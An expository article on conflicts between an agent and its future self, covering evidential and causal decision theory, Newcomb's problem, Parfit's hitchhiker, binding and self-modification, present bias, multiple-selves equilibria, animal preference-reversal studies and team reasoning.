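# Self-Modifying Agents and Conflict Between an Agent and Its Future Self

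## How a later choice can go against an earlier plan

Decision theory studies which acts are rational for an agent, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of the theory deals with single choices, but most agents act over time. An agent that looks ahead may work out the best plan and then foresee that, when the moment comes to carry out some step of it, it will prefer to do something else.

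For example, a firm that wants to keep a rival out of its market has reason to threaten a price war. Once the rival has entered, a price war would only cost the firm money, so the firm will not start one, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. The firm has not changed its aims or made a mistake, but its managers at the start would gladly have made its managers a year later carry out the threat. Philosophers and economists describe such cases as conflicts between an agent and its future self.

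### Plans and expected utility

A choice tree is a diagram of everything that may happen from some starting point. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, at others chance or another agent determines it, and every path ends in an outcome. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns to each point of choice the agent's beliefs, values, and available acts at that point. Any of these may differ between an early point and a later one.

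A plan specifies what the agent does at every choice it might face, including those it never does face. A plan that maps observations to actions is usually called a policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from the history of all past actions and observations to the next action.

To rank plans, an agent needs a probability and a utility for each outcome, where the utility is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a probability-weighted average of the utilities. The examples below count each dollar as one unit of utility, so a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 50.

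Probabilities shift with evidence, and the standard way of shifting them is conditioning. The probability of S given A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

Suppose the morning sky is dark on 40 days in 100, and rain follows on 28 of those 40. Then the probability of rain given a dark sky is 28/40, or 0.7, whatever the chance of rain over the whole year.

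An agent can judge a plan ex ante, before the relevant observations or choices, or it can judge a single act when the time comes to choose. The two judgements usually agree. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if the sky is dark will still want to take it when they see a dark sky. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it still judges it best to follow the plan it judged best at the start. Everitt and colleagues call a failure of dynamic consistency "time inconsistency" and attribute it to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That explanation fits a careless planner but not the firm with its price war, which can predict its later conduct correctly and still wish it were different.

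### Two rules for choosing, and Newcomb's problem

The simplest way to compute expected utilities is to list acts and possible states of the world in a table and weight each outcome by the probability of its state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the states must be independent of the acts. Independence may mean that the act does not cause the state or that the act provides no evidence about it, and the two main rules of decision theory differ on which of these matters.

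Let s stand for a state that the agent's act cannot causally affect, and let U(a, s) be the utility of doing act a in that state. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) then come down to one formula each, with the sum running over all the states:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

An evidential agent treats its own act as news about the world and conditions on it. A causal agent keeps the probability of anything it cannot influence where it was. (More general statements of CDT write do(a) for an intervention that sets the act by hand in a causal model and lets only its effects follow.)

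Everitt and colleagues give a case that favours the causal rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so the evidential agent does not pet it. The causal agent does, which seems to be the reasonable choice.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, supports the opposite conclusion. The figures here are from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both rules. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time and has already left, put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both.

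For the evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from both, so it takes one. The causal agent assigns some probability p to box B being full, and nothing it does now can change p. Its expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 more from both, so it takes both, whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning as easily as the agent can, so the causal agent typically finds box B empty and gets $1,000. Many philosophers accept that result. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

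The problem looks different if the causal agent considers its policy the day before the prediction, and the predictor will base her prediction on what she finds in the agent that day. The policy now affects what is in box B, so even by causal reasoning one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent would like to be a one-boxer tomorrow, but it knows that it will not be. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) adds an important qualification: the causal verdict depends on which earlier moment one picks and on how the predictor works. If she reads the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent considering its policy at any later time already favours two-boxing.

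In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees two full boxes knows exactly what each act will bring. The causal agent takes both. So does the evidential agent, because its act is no longer evidence about a million dollars that it can see. EDT therefore incurs the loss that it avoids in the original problem. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both agents, given advance notice, would commit themselves to leaving the $1,000.

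### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same structure appears in a story without boxes, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers a lift to the city if the agent will go to a cash machine on arrival and pay her $1,000. She will have no means of enforcing this, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying about what it will do. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. Counting death in the desert as zero, the outcomes are these:

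| | Driver expects payment and gives the lift | Driver expects refusal and drives off |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to pay | $999,000 (probability 0.99) | $0 (probability 0.01) |
| Plan to refuse | $1,000,000 (probability 0.01) | $0 (probability 0.99) |

In the desert, the plan to pay is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. The plan to refuse is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying is the better plan by $979,010, and it would still be clearly better if the agent valued its life at a somewhat different figure.

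Once the agent reaches the city, it is safe and the driver cannot take back the rescue. Paying would leave it with $999,000, and refusing would leave it with $1,000,000. The causal agent refuses because paying has no good effect. The evidential agent also refuses because, given that it is already in the city, paying would only be evidence that it loses $1,000. An agent of either kind that is clever enough to predict this refusal cannot sincerely promise in the desert to pay, so in 99 cases out of 100 the driver leaves without it.

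The argument holds even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability q, the plan to pay is better whenever q × $999,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000, which is true for any q above about 0.5003. At 51% accuracy, the plan to pay is worth $509,490 and the plan not to pay is worth $490,000. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that, when the stakes are high enough, a predictor need not be much better than random, and they mention employers who judge whether a candidate is trustworthy.

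Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker's problem precisely equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The payoffs support this, since adding $1,000 to every outcome in the table gives the payoffs of the two full boxes and of the empty one (assuming that an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000). Yet many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, while the common view is that one should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means cheating someone who saved your life. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is weaker evidence about rational choice than it first seems, because it may be partly about gratitude and promises.

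### Where the conflict comes from

A later self can depart from an earlier plan because its values have changed. Odysseus wants to sail past the Sirens but knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Similarly, a person may prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it comes close, a pattern economists study as discounting. In these cases the two selves want different things, and their conflict resembles one between two people.

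A change of information can divide them as well. Learning does not usually cause trouble, since a good plan already provides for whatever the agent may learn, as the umbrella plan did. Trouble arises where the evidence reverses the agent's ranking of acts in a way that the earlier self would have wished to prevent. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. An evidential agent that has not looked will take one box. Once it has looked, it will take both, whether the box is full or empty. It foresees this and declines to look, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that in the transparent version such an agent would even pay for a blindfold. (Updateless choice, a proposal to select the policy that is best by a fixed prior and then stick to it, is a response to cases of this sort.)

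The remaining source of conflict is that the later act can no longer cause what the plan would have caused. This can happen even if the agent's values stay the same and it learns nothing new. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem wants money throughout, and it may learn nothing unexpected between the day of the prediction and the day of the choice. Its policy could help to fill the box on the first day, but its act on the second day comes too late to do so.

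The hitchhiker's values also stay the same from the desert to the city, but by then it can no longer influence the driver. For a causal agent, this loss of causal power explains why it goes against its plan to pay. The hitchhiker has also learned that it is safe, but a variation of the story shows that the causal agent would refuse to pay even without this information. Suppose the driver has already decided, but the agent is too dazed to know whether it is in her car or still in the desert. It can sign an order that pays her $1,000 only if she has rescued it. The causal agent refuses to sign, because its signature cannot bring about a rescue and can only make one more expensive. The evidential agent signs, because signing is excellent evidence of rescue if the driver's forecast also covers this choice. The evidential agent's later self therefore goes against the plan because it has learned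 that it is safe.

### Binding and self-modification

An agent that foresees such a conflict has reason to bind itself, either by making the later act unavoidable or by performing it now. A hitchhiker with cash could hand over the $1,000 in the desert, and one with a telephone could order a transfer it cannot cancel. On the figures above, an agent would gain by paying any amount less than $979,010 for a way to bind itself.

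Meacham distinguishes this idea of binding from another with the same name. In the first, the agent has extra acts on its decision tree, each of which leads straight to the outcome that some course of action would have reached. In the second, the agent has unusual willpower and always does what it planned to do. Meacham observes that willpower does not help an agent that follows standard decision theory throughout. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent would have acted that way anyway, and if the plan does not, carrying it out would violate the theory. Extra acts do help, and "binding" here always refers to them.

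Contracts and penalties come close to binding an agent by changing the payoff of a later choice while leaving the choice open. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that faces Newcomb's problem may spend $300,000 on a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then gain $1,000 but trigger the $2,000 payment, so even a causal agent takes one box. Against a near-perfect predictor, it ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. The agent signs only if it can do so before the prediction, because a contract signed afterwards could not affect what is in the box.

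An agent can go further by modifying itself, which means changing its own decision rule, values or beliefs, or building a successor that has different ones. A successor is any later version of an agent, whether it results from the passage of time, learning or deliberate rewriting. A person in the desert who doesn't trust their later self in the city to pay can do little about it without outside help, but a program that can edit its own code can replace that later self with one that pays. Judged by what it causes, this edit is an ordinary act with a very good effect, provided the program makes it before the driver decides. Such a program may also meet accurate predictors more often than people do because, as Everitt and colleagues note, others may have access to its source code.

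Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. He supports this with thought experiments about idealised agents, and his claim depends on the agent being able to foresee such problems and make the edit safely. Making the edit safely is not trivial because self-modification, unlike binding, leaves a successor that still has a choice and may have the same power to edit. If the agent adds only an instruction to pay the driver, a successor that otherwise reasons as before will reach the city, see that deleting the instruction saves $1,000, and delete it. A secure edit has to change the rule the successor would use to judge further edits.

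## Later selves as separate players in a game

An agent that expects to change course can treat its later self much as it would another person. Economists formalize this by splitting the agent into a series of players, called selves, each of which makes the agent's choices for one period. Each self takes earlier selves' choices as given and must consider what later selves will do. The selves usually have the same tastes and differ only in which period they treat as the present, so they have far more in common than an agent has with a successor whose goals it has rewritten.

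The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that in general they will not, and described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals". Thomas Schelling, another economist, later gave the name "egonomics" to the study of how people manage their own future conduct, for example by putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed.

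### Why some plans survive reconsideration

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock of goods to spread over a number of years and gives each year's enjoyment a weight, which can depend on the calendar date or on the distance from the present. A person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or because it is tomorrow. The birthday matters as much a year ahead as a day ahead, but a weight that depends on distance changes as the date approaches, so the consumer may later want to change the plan.

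Let D(n) be the weight on enjoyment n years ahead, with D(0) = 1. In 1956, a consumer who is dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 compares D(1) with D(2). A year later the same consumer compares D(0) with D(1). The plan survives only if the two comparisons agree:

D(2) / D(1) = D(1) / D(0)

For this to hold for every pair of neighbouring years, D(n) must equal kⁿ for some constant k. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the harmony case. With k = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so 1958 counts for 90% as much as 1957 whether the consumer compares them in 1956 or in 1957. If the weights are instead 1, 0.5 and 0.4, 1958 counts for 80% as much as 1957 when seen from 1956, but only half as much once 1957 arrives. A consumer who planned in 1956 to save for 1958 will therefore spend more in 1957 than planned.

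An exponential discounter can be impatient. A consumer with k = 0.1 cares very little about next year but will never abandon a plan because of that.

Strotz supposed that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future, and that upbringing teaches many of them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought people who discounted in other ways could still be rational if they took into account the coming conflict with their later selves. They could do so through precommitment, which means binding the later self or setting penalties for it, or through consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

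Strotz found precommitment throughout economic life. People bought insurance policies and joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor returns, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments even though taking it in nine would have earned him interest. He was more puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He thought this was because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so also value keeping their options open.

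### A task that looks better from the day before

Present bias is the most common model of such conflict. Each self gives full weight to utility today and a weight of β × δⁿ to utility n days away. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and β, which is less than 1, further reduces the weight of everything after today. Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 1, and the agent can do a task only on Tuesday. The task lowers utility by 6 units that day and raises it by 10 on Wednesday.

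On Monday, the task is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2.

On Tuesday, it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

Monday's self wants the agent to do the task and Tuesday's self does not, although the agent has learned nothing in between. On Monday both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally, but by Tuesday the cost is immediate and β shrinks only the benefit.

A naive agent wrongly expects its later self to share its present view. On Monday it plans to do the task, and on Tuesday it drops the plan. If the task needs materials that cost 1 unit on Monday, the naive agent buys them and wastes them. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it will refuse on Tuesday, so it saves the unit by buying nothing, but the task still does not get done. Only an agent that can bind itself on Monday does the task, and it gains 2 units, as valued on Monday.

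Monday's self would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of utility that day to bind its successor. If the loss fell on Tuesday instead, it would accept up to 4, because it counts Tuesday's losses at half. A penalty could require even less sacrifice. Tuesday's self loses 1 by doing the task, so a penalty of slightly more than 1, due the same day for not doing it, is enough to make it do the task, and it never incurs the penalty. A penalty due on Wednesday would have to exceed 2, because Tuesday's self would count it at half.

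Tuesday's self would pay up to 1 to escape the bond. Whether the bond is an improvement depends on which self's valuation counts, and Strotz doubted that economics could settle this. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate. One brother dies each year, and the next eldest takes over with favourites of his own. In practice, though, Strotz was willing to trust a person's judgement about how to divide things among future dates, provided none of them was close. By that standard Monday's self has some claim to priority, although Tuesday is only a day away and Strotz had a couple of years in mind.

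### Working backwards from the last choice

A sophisticated agent can solve the game by backward induction when there is a last choice. It works out what the last self will do, then what the self before it will do given that, and so on back to the present. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* explains the method with an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. You go to the cinema every Saturday, but you must skip one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and each Saturday's self gives its own film double weight.

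A planner would write the report in the first week and miss a film worth 3. The naive agent counts tonight's film double, so on the first Saturday it values that film at 6 and next week's at 5. It goes out and plans to write next week. It delays again on the second Saturday (10 against 8) and the third (16 against 13). In the fourth week it has to write the report and misses the best film.

The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the end. If the report is still unwritten in week 3, that week's self will go to the cinema, because it values its own film at 16 and the last one at only 13. The week 2 self foresees this, so it compares missing its own film, a loss of 10, with missing the last one, a loss of 13, and will write the report. The week 1 self would rather lose 5 next week than 6 tonight, so it goes to the cinema, relying on the week 2 self to write the report, which it does. Foresight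 has reduced the loss from 13 to 5, but not to 3.

Game theorists call such a solution an equilibrium. No self could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if this remains true after every possible history, including histories that will never occur. This requirement rules out empty threats, such as a firm's threat to start a price war when it would not carry it out. In the cinema example, backward induction leaves exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

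### Why there can be several equilibria

If no self knows that it is the last, we can't work backwards from a final choice, and the selves can sustain more than one pattern of behavior. Now suppose that the task, in which the agent gives up 6 to gain 10, comes up every day. After each day there is a 10% chance that it never comes up again, so the expected number of further opportunities is 9.

In one equilibrium, no self ever works, because a self that worked alone would lose 1 and no later self would respond to its effort. In another, each self works as long as all its predecessors have worked, and after a single lapse no self works again. A self that works in this second equilibrium loses 1 on its own task but preserves an expected 9 later tasks, each worth 2 to it, for a net gain of 17. If it lapses, it gets 0. The threat to stop working is credible because never working is itself an equilibrium,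 so no self can gain by working alone after a lapse.

The good equilibrium is still fragile. After a lapse, all the remaining selves would be better off if they agreed to forget it and start again. But if today's self expects this forgiveness, it can rest today without losing the later tasks, which is worth 18 rather than 17. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes the same temptation in someone who is afraid of eating poisoned food. Testing a meal is a small nuisance that becomes a large one if repeated at every meal for life. The person would most like to test only this once, but doing so gives later selves a reason to distrust earlier ones in turn. The stable patterns are therefore to test always or never.

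Present bias also affects games between different people. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present biased preferences*, compare present-biased players with ordinary players who discount exponentially. Present-biased players can sustain only payoffs that ordinary players with discount factor δ can also sustain. Chade and colleagues show that present-biased players do at least as well as ordinary players who discount by β × δ per period in a class of symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, but not in general.

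Selves can get stuck with a poor outcome even when they have no present bias and all want the same thing. Suppose an agent chooses 0, 1 or 2 every day and receives that number as its reward. Every self discounts future rewards exponentially, with the same discount factor of 0.9. Choosing 2 forever is best, and is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. But suppose each self chooses 1 if every earlier self has chosen 1, and chooses 0 otherwise. If all earlier selves have chosen 1, a self that also chooses 1 gets 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If it chooses 2, it expects a reward of 2 followed by nothing. It therefore chooses 1, and its beliefs about its successors are correct. This is a self-distrusting equilibrium, and with these rewards it exists for any discount factor of at least 0.5.

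However, it is an equilibrium only in the weaker sense. If some self did choose 2, the next self would do better to choose 2 as well, since its successors would choose 0 whatever it did. The threat that sustains the pattern is therefore not credible, and no credible threat could replace it. Let W be the lowest value that the rest of the series can have after any history. Even after the worst history, a self can choose 2, and what follows is worth at least W from the next day on. So W is at least 2 + 0.9 × W, which means that W is at least 20, the highest value possible.

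Selves with a common reward therefore avoid this trap if each can trust its successors to choose well after any history. Without that trust, they may stay in the trap indefinitely, because no self ever takes the action that would show the distrust to be mistaken. The argument does not apply to present-biased selves, who disagree about what the rest of the series is worth.

### A conflict that comes from regret

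Selves can also conflict without any discounting. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a searcher who can pay to open boxes that may contain a prize and who has no idea how likely a prize is. Without probabilities the searcher cannot maximise expected utility, so it tries to minimise its largest possible regret. Its regret is how much more it would have got if it had known from the start what the boxes contained. It can regret opening empty boxes or leaving a prize behind.

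In a simple version, two boxes cost $20 each to open and there is a possible prize of $100. The best plan is to start a search with a probability of about 73%, pick the first box at random, and always open the other box if the first is empty. The expected regret is then about $29, whether there is no prize or exactly one box holds it.

Suppose the first box was empty and the searcher recalculates the best course. If it opens the remaining box with probability q, its further regret is 20q dollars when the box is empty and 80(1 − q) dollars when the box holds the prize. The searcher minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at q = 0.8. The later self therefore gives up one time in five, although the plan was never to give up at this point.

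The selves disagree because each one prepares for its own worst case. The original plan is a best response to a 36% chance that one of the boxes holds a prize. After finding the first box empty, someone with that belief would put the chance for the other box at 22%, and a 22% chance of $100 is worth more than the $20 it costs to look. The later self drops this belief and finds a new worst case, a 20% chance, at which opening the box is worth exactly what it costs.

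In this example, a searcher that foresees the conflict and adjusts how often it begins will raise its worst-case regret by only about 30 cents. Auster and Che similarly report that, when all boxes cost the same, their main results still hold if the searcher can recalculate at each step.

### Ainslie's pigeons and the bargain between selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie looked for such conflicts in animals. In an experiment he published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a small amount of food at once or wait a few seconds for a larger amount. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then offered them a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it stopped the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds learned to bind themselves this way, pecking the earlier key consistently only when it had this effect.

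In 1981, Ainslie and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and lengthened the wait for both by the same amount. As the wait grew, the birds came to prefer the larger reward. Other researchers have found much the same. According to *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on fear and frustration in birds, changing either the delay or the amount of food typically reverses a pigeon's preference for the smaller, earlier reward.

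The reversal is the important result, because impatience alone is not a sign of conflict. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites three experiments in which rats chose the larger, later reward only 20% of the time and pigeons only 3% of the time, although it contained three times as much food. An animal with a very steep exponential discount rate would choose the same way without ever reversing its preference. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a study by James Mazur in which pigeons accepted up to 30 pecks to put off 5 pecks by 14 seconds. This resembles human procrastination, but a steep constant discount rate could also produce it.

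Even preference reversals do not prove that an agent consists of competing selves, because Gul and Pesendorfer explain them with dynamically consistent preferences. On their account, resisting a tempting option takes effort, so a person may prefer not to have it available. Someone who avoids the dessert trolley is sparing themselves that effort rather than outwitting a later self, and they would judge the effort worth avoiding at any time.

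In Ainslie's theory of willpower, people overcome this conflict without outside help by coming to see each choice as a precedent. A person considering a single cigarette may well decide to smoke it. But if they take this choice as a sign of what they will do next time, they may refuse because the whole series is at stake. Successive selves thus reach a kind of bargain in which each resists so that the later ones will too. The daily task above has the same structure, since working once was worth −1 and keeping the series going was worth 17.

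It is not obvious why one lapse should make another more likely. If today's choice is only a sign of tomorrow's, a person who resists for that reason is reasoning like an evidential agent. A causal agent would object that refusing a cigarette to get good news about oneself does not change what one will do tomorrow. People sometimes act for the sake of good news. In an experiment by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people kept a hand in very cold water longer if they believed that tolerating it was a sign of a healthy heart, and for less time if they believed it was a sign of an unhealthy one.

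In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004), a lapse can cause later lapses, not just predict them. People in the model do not know exactly how strong their will is, and they remember what they did better than why they did it. Someone who remembers eating the cake but not how strong the craving was will conclude that they probably have little self-control, and may then see no point in starting another diet. Because the lapse harms the later self by changing what it believes, even an agent that considers only the effects of its actions has reason to avoid it. This depends on imperfect memory, since a person who accurately recalled their past motives would learn nothing about themselves from the mere fact that they ate the cake.

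In the model, people with more confidence in their willpower exercise more self-control, even if their preferences are the same as those of less confident people. People also restrain themselves more when a situation recurs and when they are likely to be reminded of their lapses. A period of strict outside control makes a person less likely to trust their willpower enough to test it later. Fear of looking weak to oneself can also lead to too much restraint. Someone with this fear may treat every small decision as a test and become a miser or a workaholic. Bénabou and Tirole expect this mostly in people with little self-confidence whose excuses are hard to verify.

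Bénabou and Tirole support the model with evidence that people follow such rules. In one American survey, 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed budget, and 45% of those said that their spending would otherwise rise a great deal. In another study, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage over a cash prize of equal or greater value, explaining that they would only have spent the money on something sensible. These findings show that the rules exist and that some people find their own too strict, but not that concern for one's reputation with oneself enforces them. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had tested this directly. The closest was an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, which supported the related idea that people resist temptation because they fear that giving in once would mean giving in again.

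A 2025 model by de Font-Reaulx also relies on reputation. A "day" self makes commitments and a "night" self decides whether to keep them. The night self has a reason to keep them because its reputation will matter in later rounds. De Font-Reaulx therefore has to assume that the same two selves return in every round, even though each round stands for a different day. If every night brought a new self, only its successors would benefit from the reputation it built, so it would keep the commitments only if it cared enough about those successors.

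### Can anyone bargain with a past self?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma doubts that the language of bargaining fits. Her example is a conference in a beautiful city. You would like to go and work in the evenings, but you would rather stay home than go and spend the evenings on the beach. You foresee that once you are there you will prefer the beach, so you stay home, although even your tempted self would rather have gone and worked than not gone at all. The two selves seem able to make a deal: the earlier one agrees to travel and the later one agrees to work. David Hume's two farmers, whose crops ripen at different times, gain from a similar deal by helping each other with the harvest.

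Thoma argues that the comparison fails however one thinks of the past self. If it was a different person, it made its plan without consulting you, because you did not yet exist. If a neighbour harvests your field unasked while you are asleep, neither fairness nor self-interest requires you to return the favour. If the past self was you, you have changed your mind, and people who change their minds are normally free to change their plans. The earlier self is also gone by the time the later one has to do its part, so it can neither demand that the favour be returned nor retaliate if it isn't.

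This objection is strong against the idea that we owe something to our past selves, but weaker against Ainslie's theory. In a series of similar choices, only later selves can punish a lapse, by losing trust and giving up, and today's self cares about how they will act. The bargain is with those later selves, and it depends on there being a series of choices. Someone who attends a conference once, in a city they will never visit again, may have no such series to protect, unless they see the week as a test of their willpower in general.

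Perhaps, then, a decision has some force of its own. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) considers a lecturer who wants to make sure she spills ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink, which would leave her the choice but change its payoffs. Or she could decide to do it. An ordinary decision neither forces the later self nor manipulates it, so its influence is hard to explain. Ferrero recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds, back at the table, that the resolution is now only a memory and that he can undo it by the same will that made it.

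Ferrero answers that decisions rely on the stability of the reasons behind them. If the reasons for spilling the ink still hold tomorrow, the lecturer can trust her memory of having thought the matter through and does not need to start again. This seems right for most everyday plans, but it helps little against temptation, where the agent knows that its later self will weigh the reasons differently.

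### The person over time as a team

Gold thinks the model of separate selves leaves something out. She imagines a woman crossing a two-lane street. On the standard model, her first self walks to the middle because it predicts that her second self will prefer to go on rather than back. The prediction is correct and she gets across, but no one in the model ever decides to cross the street. Gold adds a second kind of agent, the person over time, and borrows the theory of team reasoning to describe how it acts.

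Economists developed team reasoning for groups. Suppose two players must each choose "high" or "low" without consulting each other. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. High is the right choice, yet standard game theory cannot single it out, because low is also the best reply to a partner who chooses low. Making the players care more about each other would not help, since they already want the same outcome. They can solve the problem by asking "What should we do?" and then each doing their part. In Gold's version, a present self asks what the person over time should do.

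Her main example is Jo, who has an exam on the third day and can study or rest on each of the two days before it. Studying costs her 3 on the day. Each day of study adds 5 to her utility on the day of the exam. Each self counts its own experience double. The table gives the value of each course to each self:

| Jo's choices | First self | Second self | Self at the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 1 | 1 | 14 |
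| Study, rest | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| Rest, study | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| Rest, rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first two selves does better by resting, whatever the other does, so Jo never studies. All three selves would prefer studying on both days to never studying, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A self that identifies with the whole person adds up the undoubled utilities instead. Two days of study yield a total of 10 − 6 = 4, so that self studies.

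Gold sees that this is too easy. Each day of study is good for Jo as a whole whatever she does on the other day, so a self that cared equally about all three days would study without any thought of a team. She therefore changes the exam so that Jo passes, and gains 10, only if she studies on both days. One day of study is now a waste of 3. If p is the probability that the second self will also reason as a member of the team, the first self should study when:

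4 × p − 3 × (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 3/7

This matches the common feeling that there is no point in starting a diet one does not expect to keep. It also shows how a lapse could do harm within a team. If the lapse lowered a person's trust in their later selves from 60% to 40%, the person would no longer start.

But the change to the exam weakens the conflict it was meant to illustrate. Suppose the first self has studied and the second still counts its own experience double. By studying, the second self would lose 3, counted double, and gain 10 for its successor, so it will study without thinking of itself as part of a team. The first self can foresee this and will study too. Gold's figures for this version avoid the problem because the second self, if it does not identify with the team, considers only its own experience. The conflict arises only if the second self gives its successor's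 experience less than 3/10 of the weight it gives its own, so team reasoning is needed in this version only when present bias is severe.

Gold also uses the theory to explain resolutions. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that willpower consists in not reconsidering them. Gold objects that a self that remembers making a resolution against temptation also knows why it made it, namely that its later self would want something else. Judged purely by what it now wants, it has every reason to reconsider. If it identifies with the whole person, it shares the aims of the self that made the resolution and can simply carry it out. (Resolute choice, by contrast, asks the later self to follow the plan because it was adopted as best.)

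Team reasoning also offers a reply to Thoma, because team members do their part without owing each other anything. The reply depends on the version of the theory. Robert Sugden treats team reasoning as a contract for mutual advantage, in which people cooperate only if they are assured that the others will. Gold doubts that reciprocity makes sense within one life. She prefers Michael Bacharach's account, which treats whether someone sees a problem as "mine" or "ours" as a psychological fact.

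The drawback of that choice is that if identifying with the whole person is something that happens to a self, then a self that doesn't identify this way makes no mistake in its reasoning when it rests. Gold accepts that a self must already have its aims before it can reason about how to achieve them. (Defenders of time-slice rationality go further and judge an agent only by its state at the time.) Gold instead offers a suggestion about causes. In studies by the psychologist Daniel Bartels and his colleagues, people who felt more closely connected to their future selves were more patient, and the researchers could increase people's patience by strengthening that feeling.

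## Successors with different values or beliefs

Someone who gives in to a cigarette usually still shares most of the aims they had when they resolved to stop. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a deeper disagreement, between a young Russian nobleman and his later self. The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. By the time he inherits, he is no longer a socialist. He asks for her consent to revoke the document, and she refuses.

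The older man has thought about it and wants to keep the land, and he may go on wanting to for the rest of his life. In a case of present bias, by contrast, his preference would be a passing temptation.

Parfit approves of the wife's refusal. On his view, a person's identity over time consists of overlapping links of memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. Only the self that received a promise can release the person who made it, and the young socialist no longer exists to do so.

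Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts this view of promises for the sake of argument and finds that it undermines Parfit's own verdict. If the two selves are so distinct that the older man cannot release his wife, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. The wife has also aged about twenty years, so she may be a new self whom the old promise does not bind. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her. Beck thinks nobody can know whether these cancel out.

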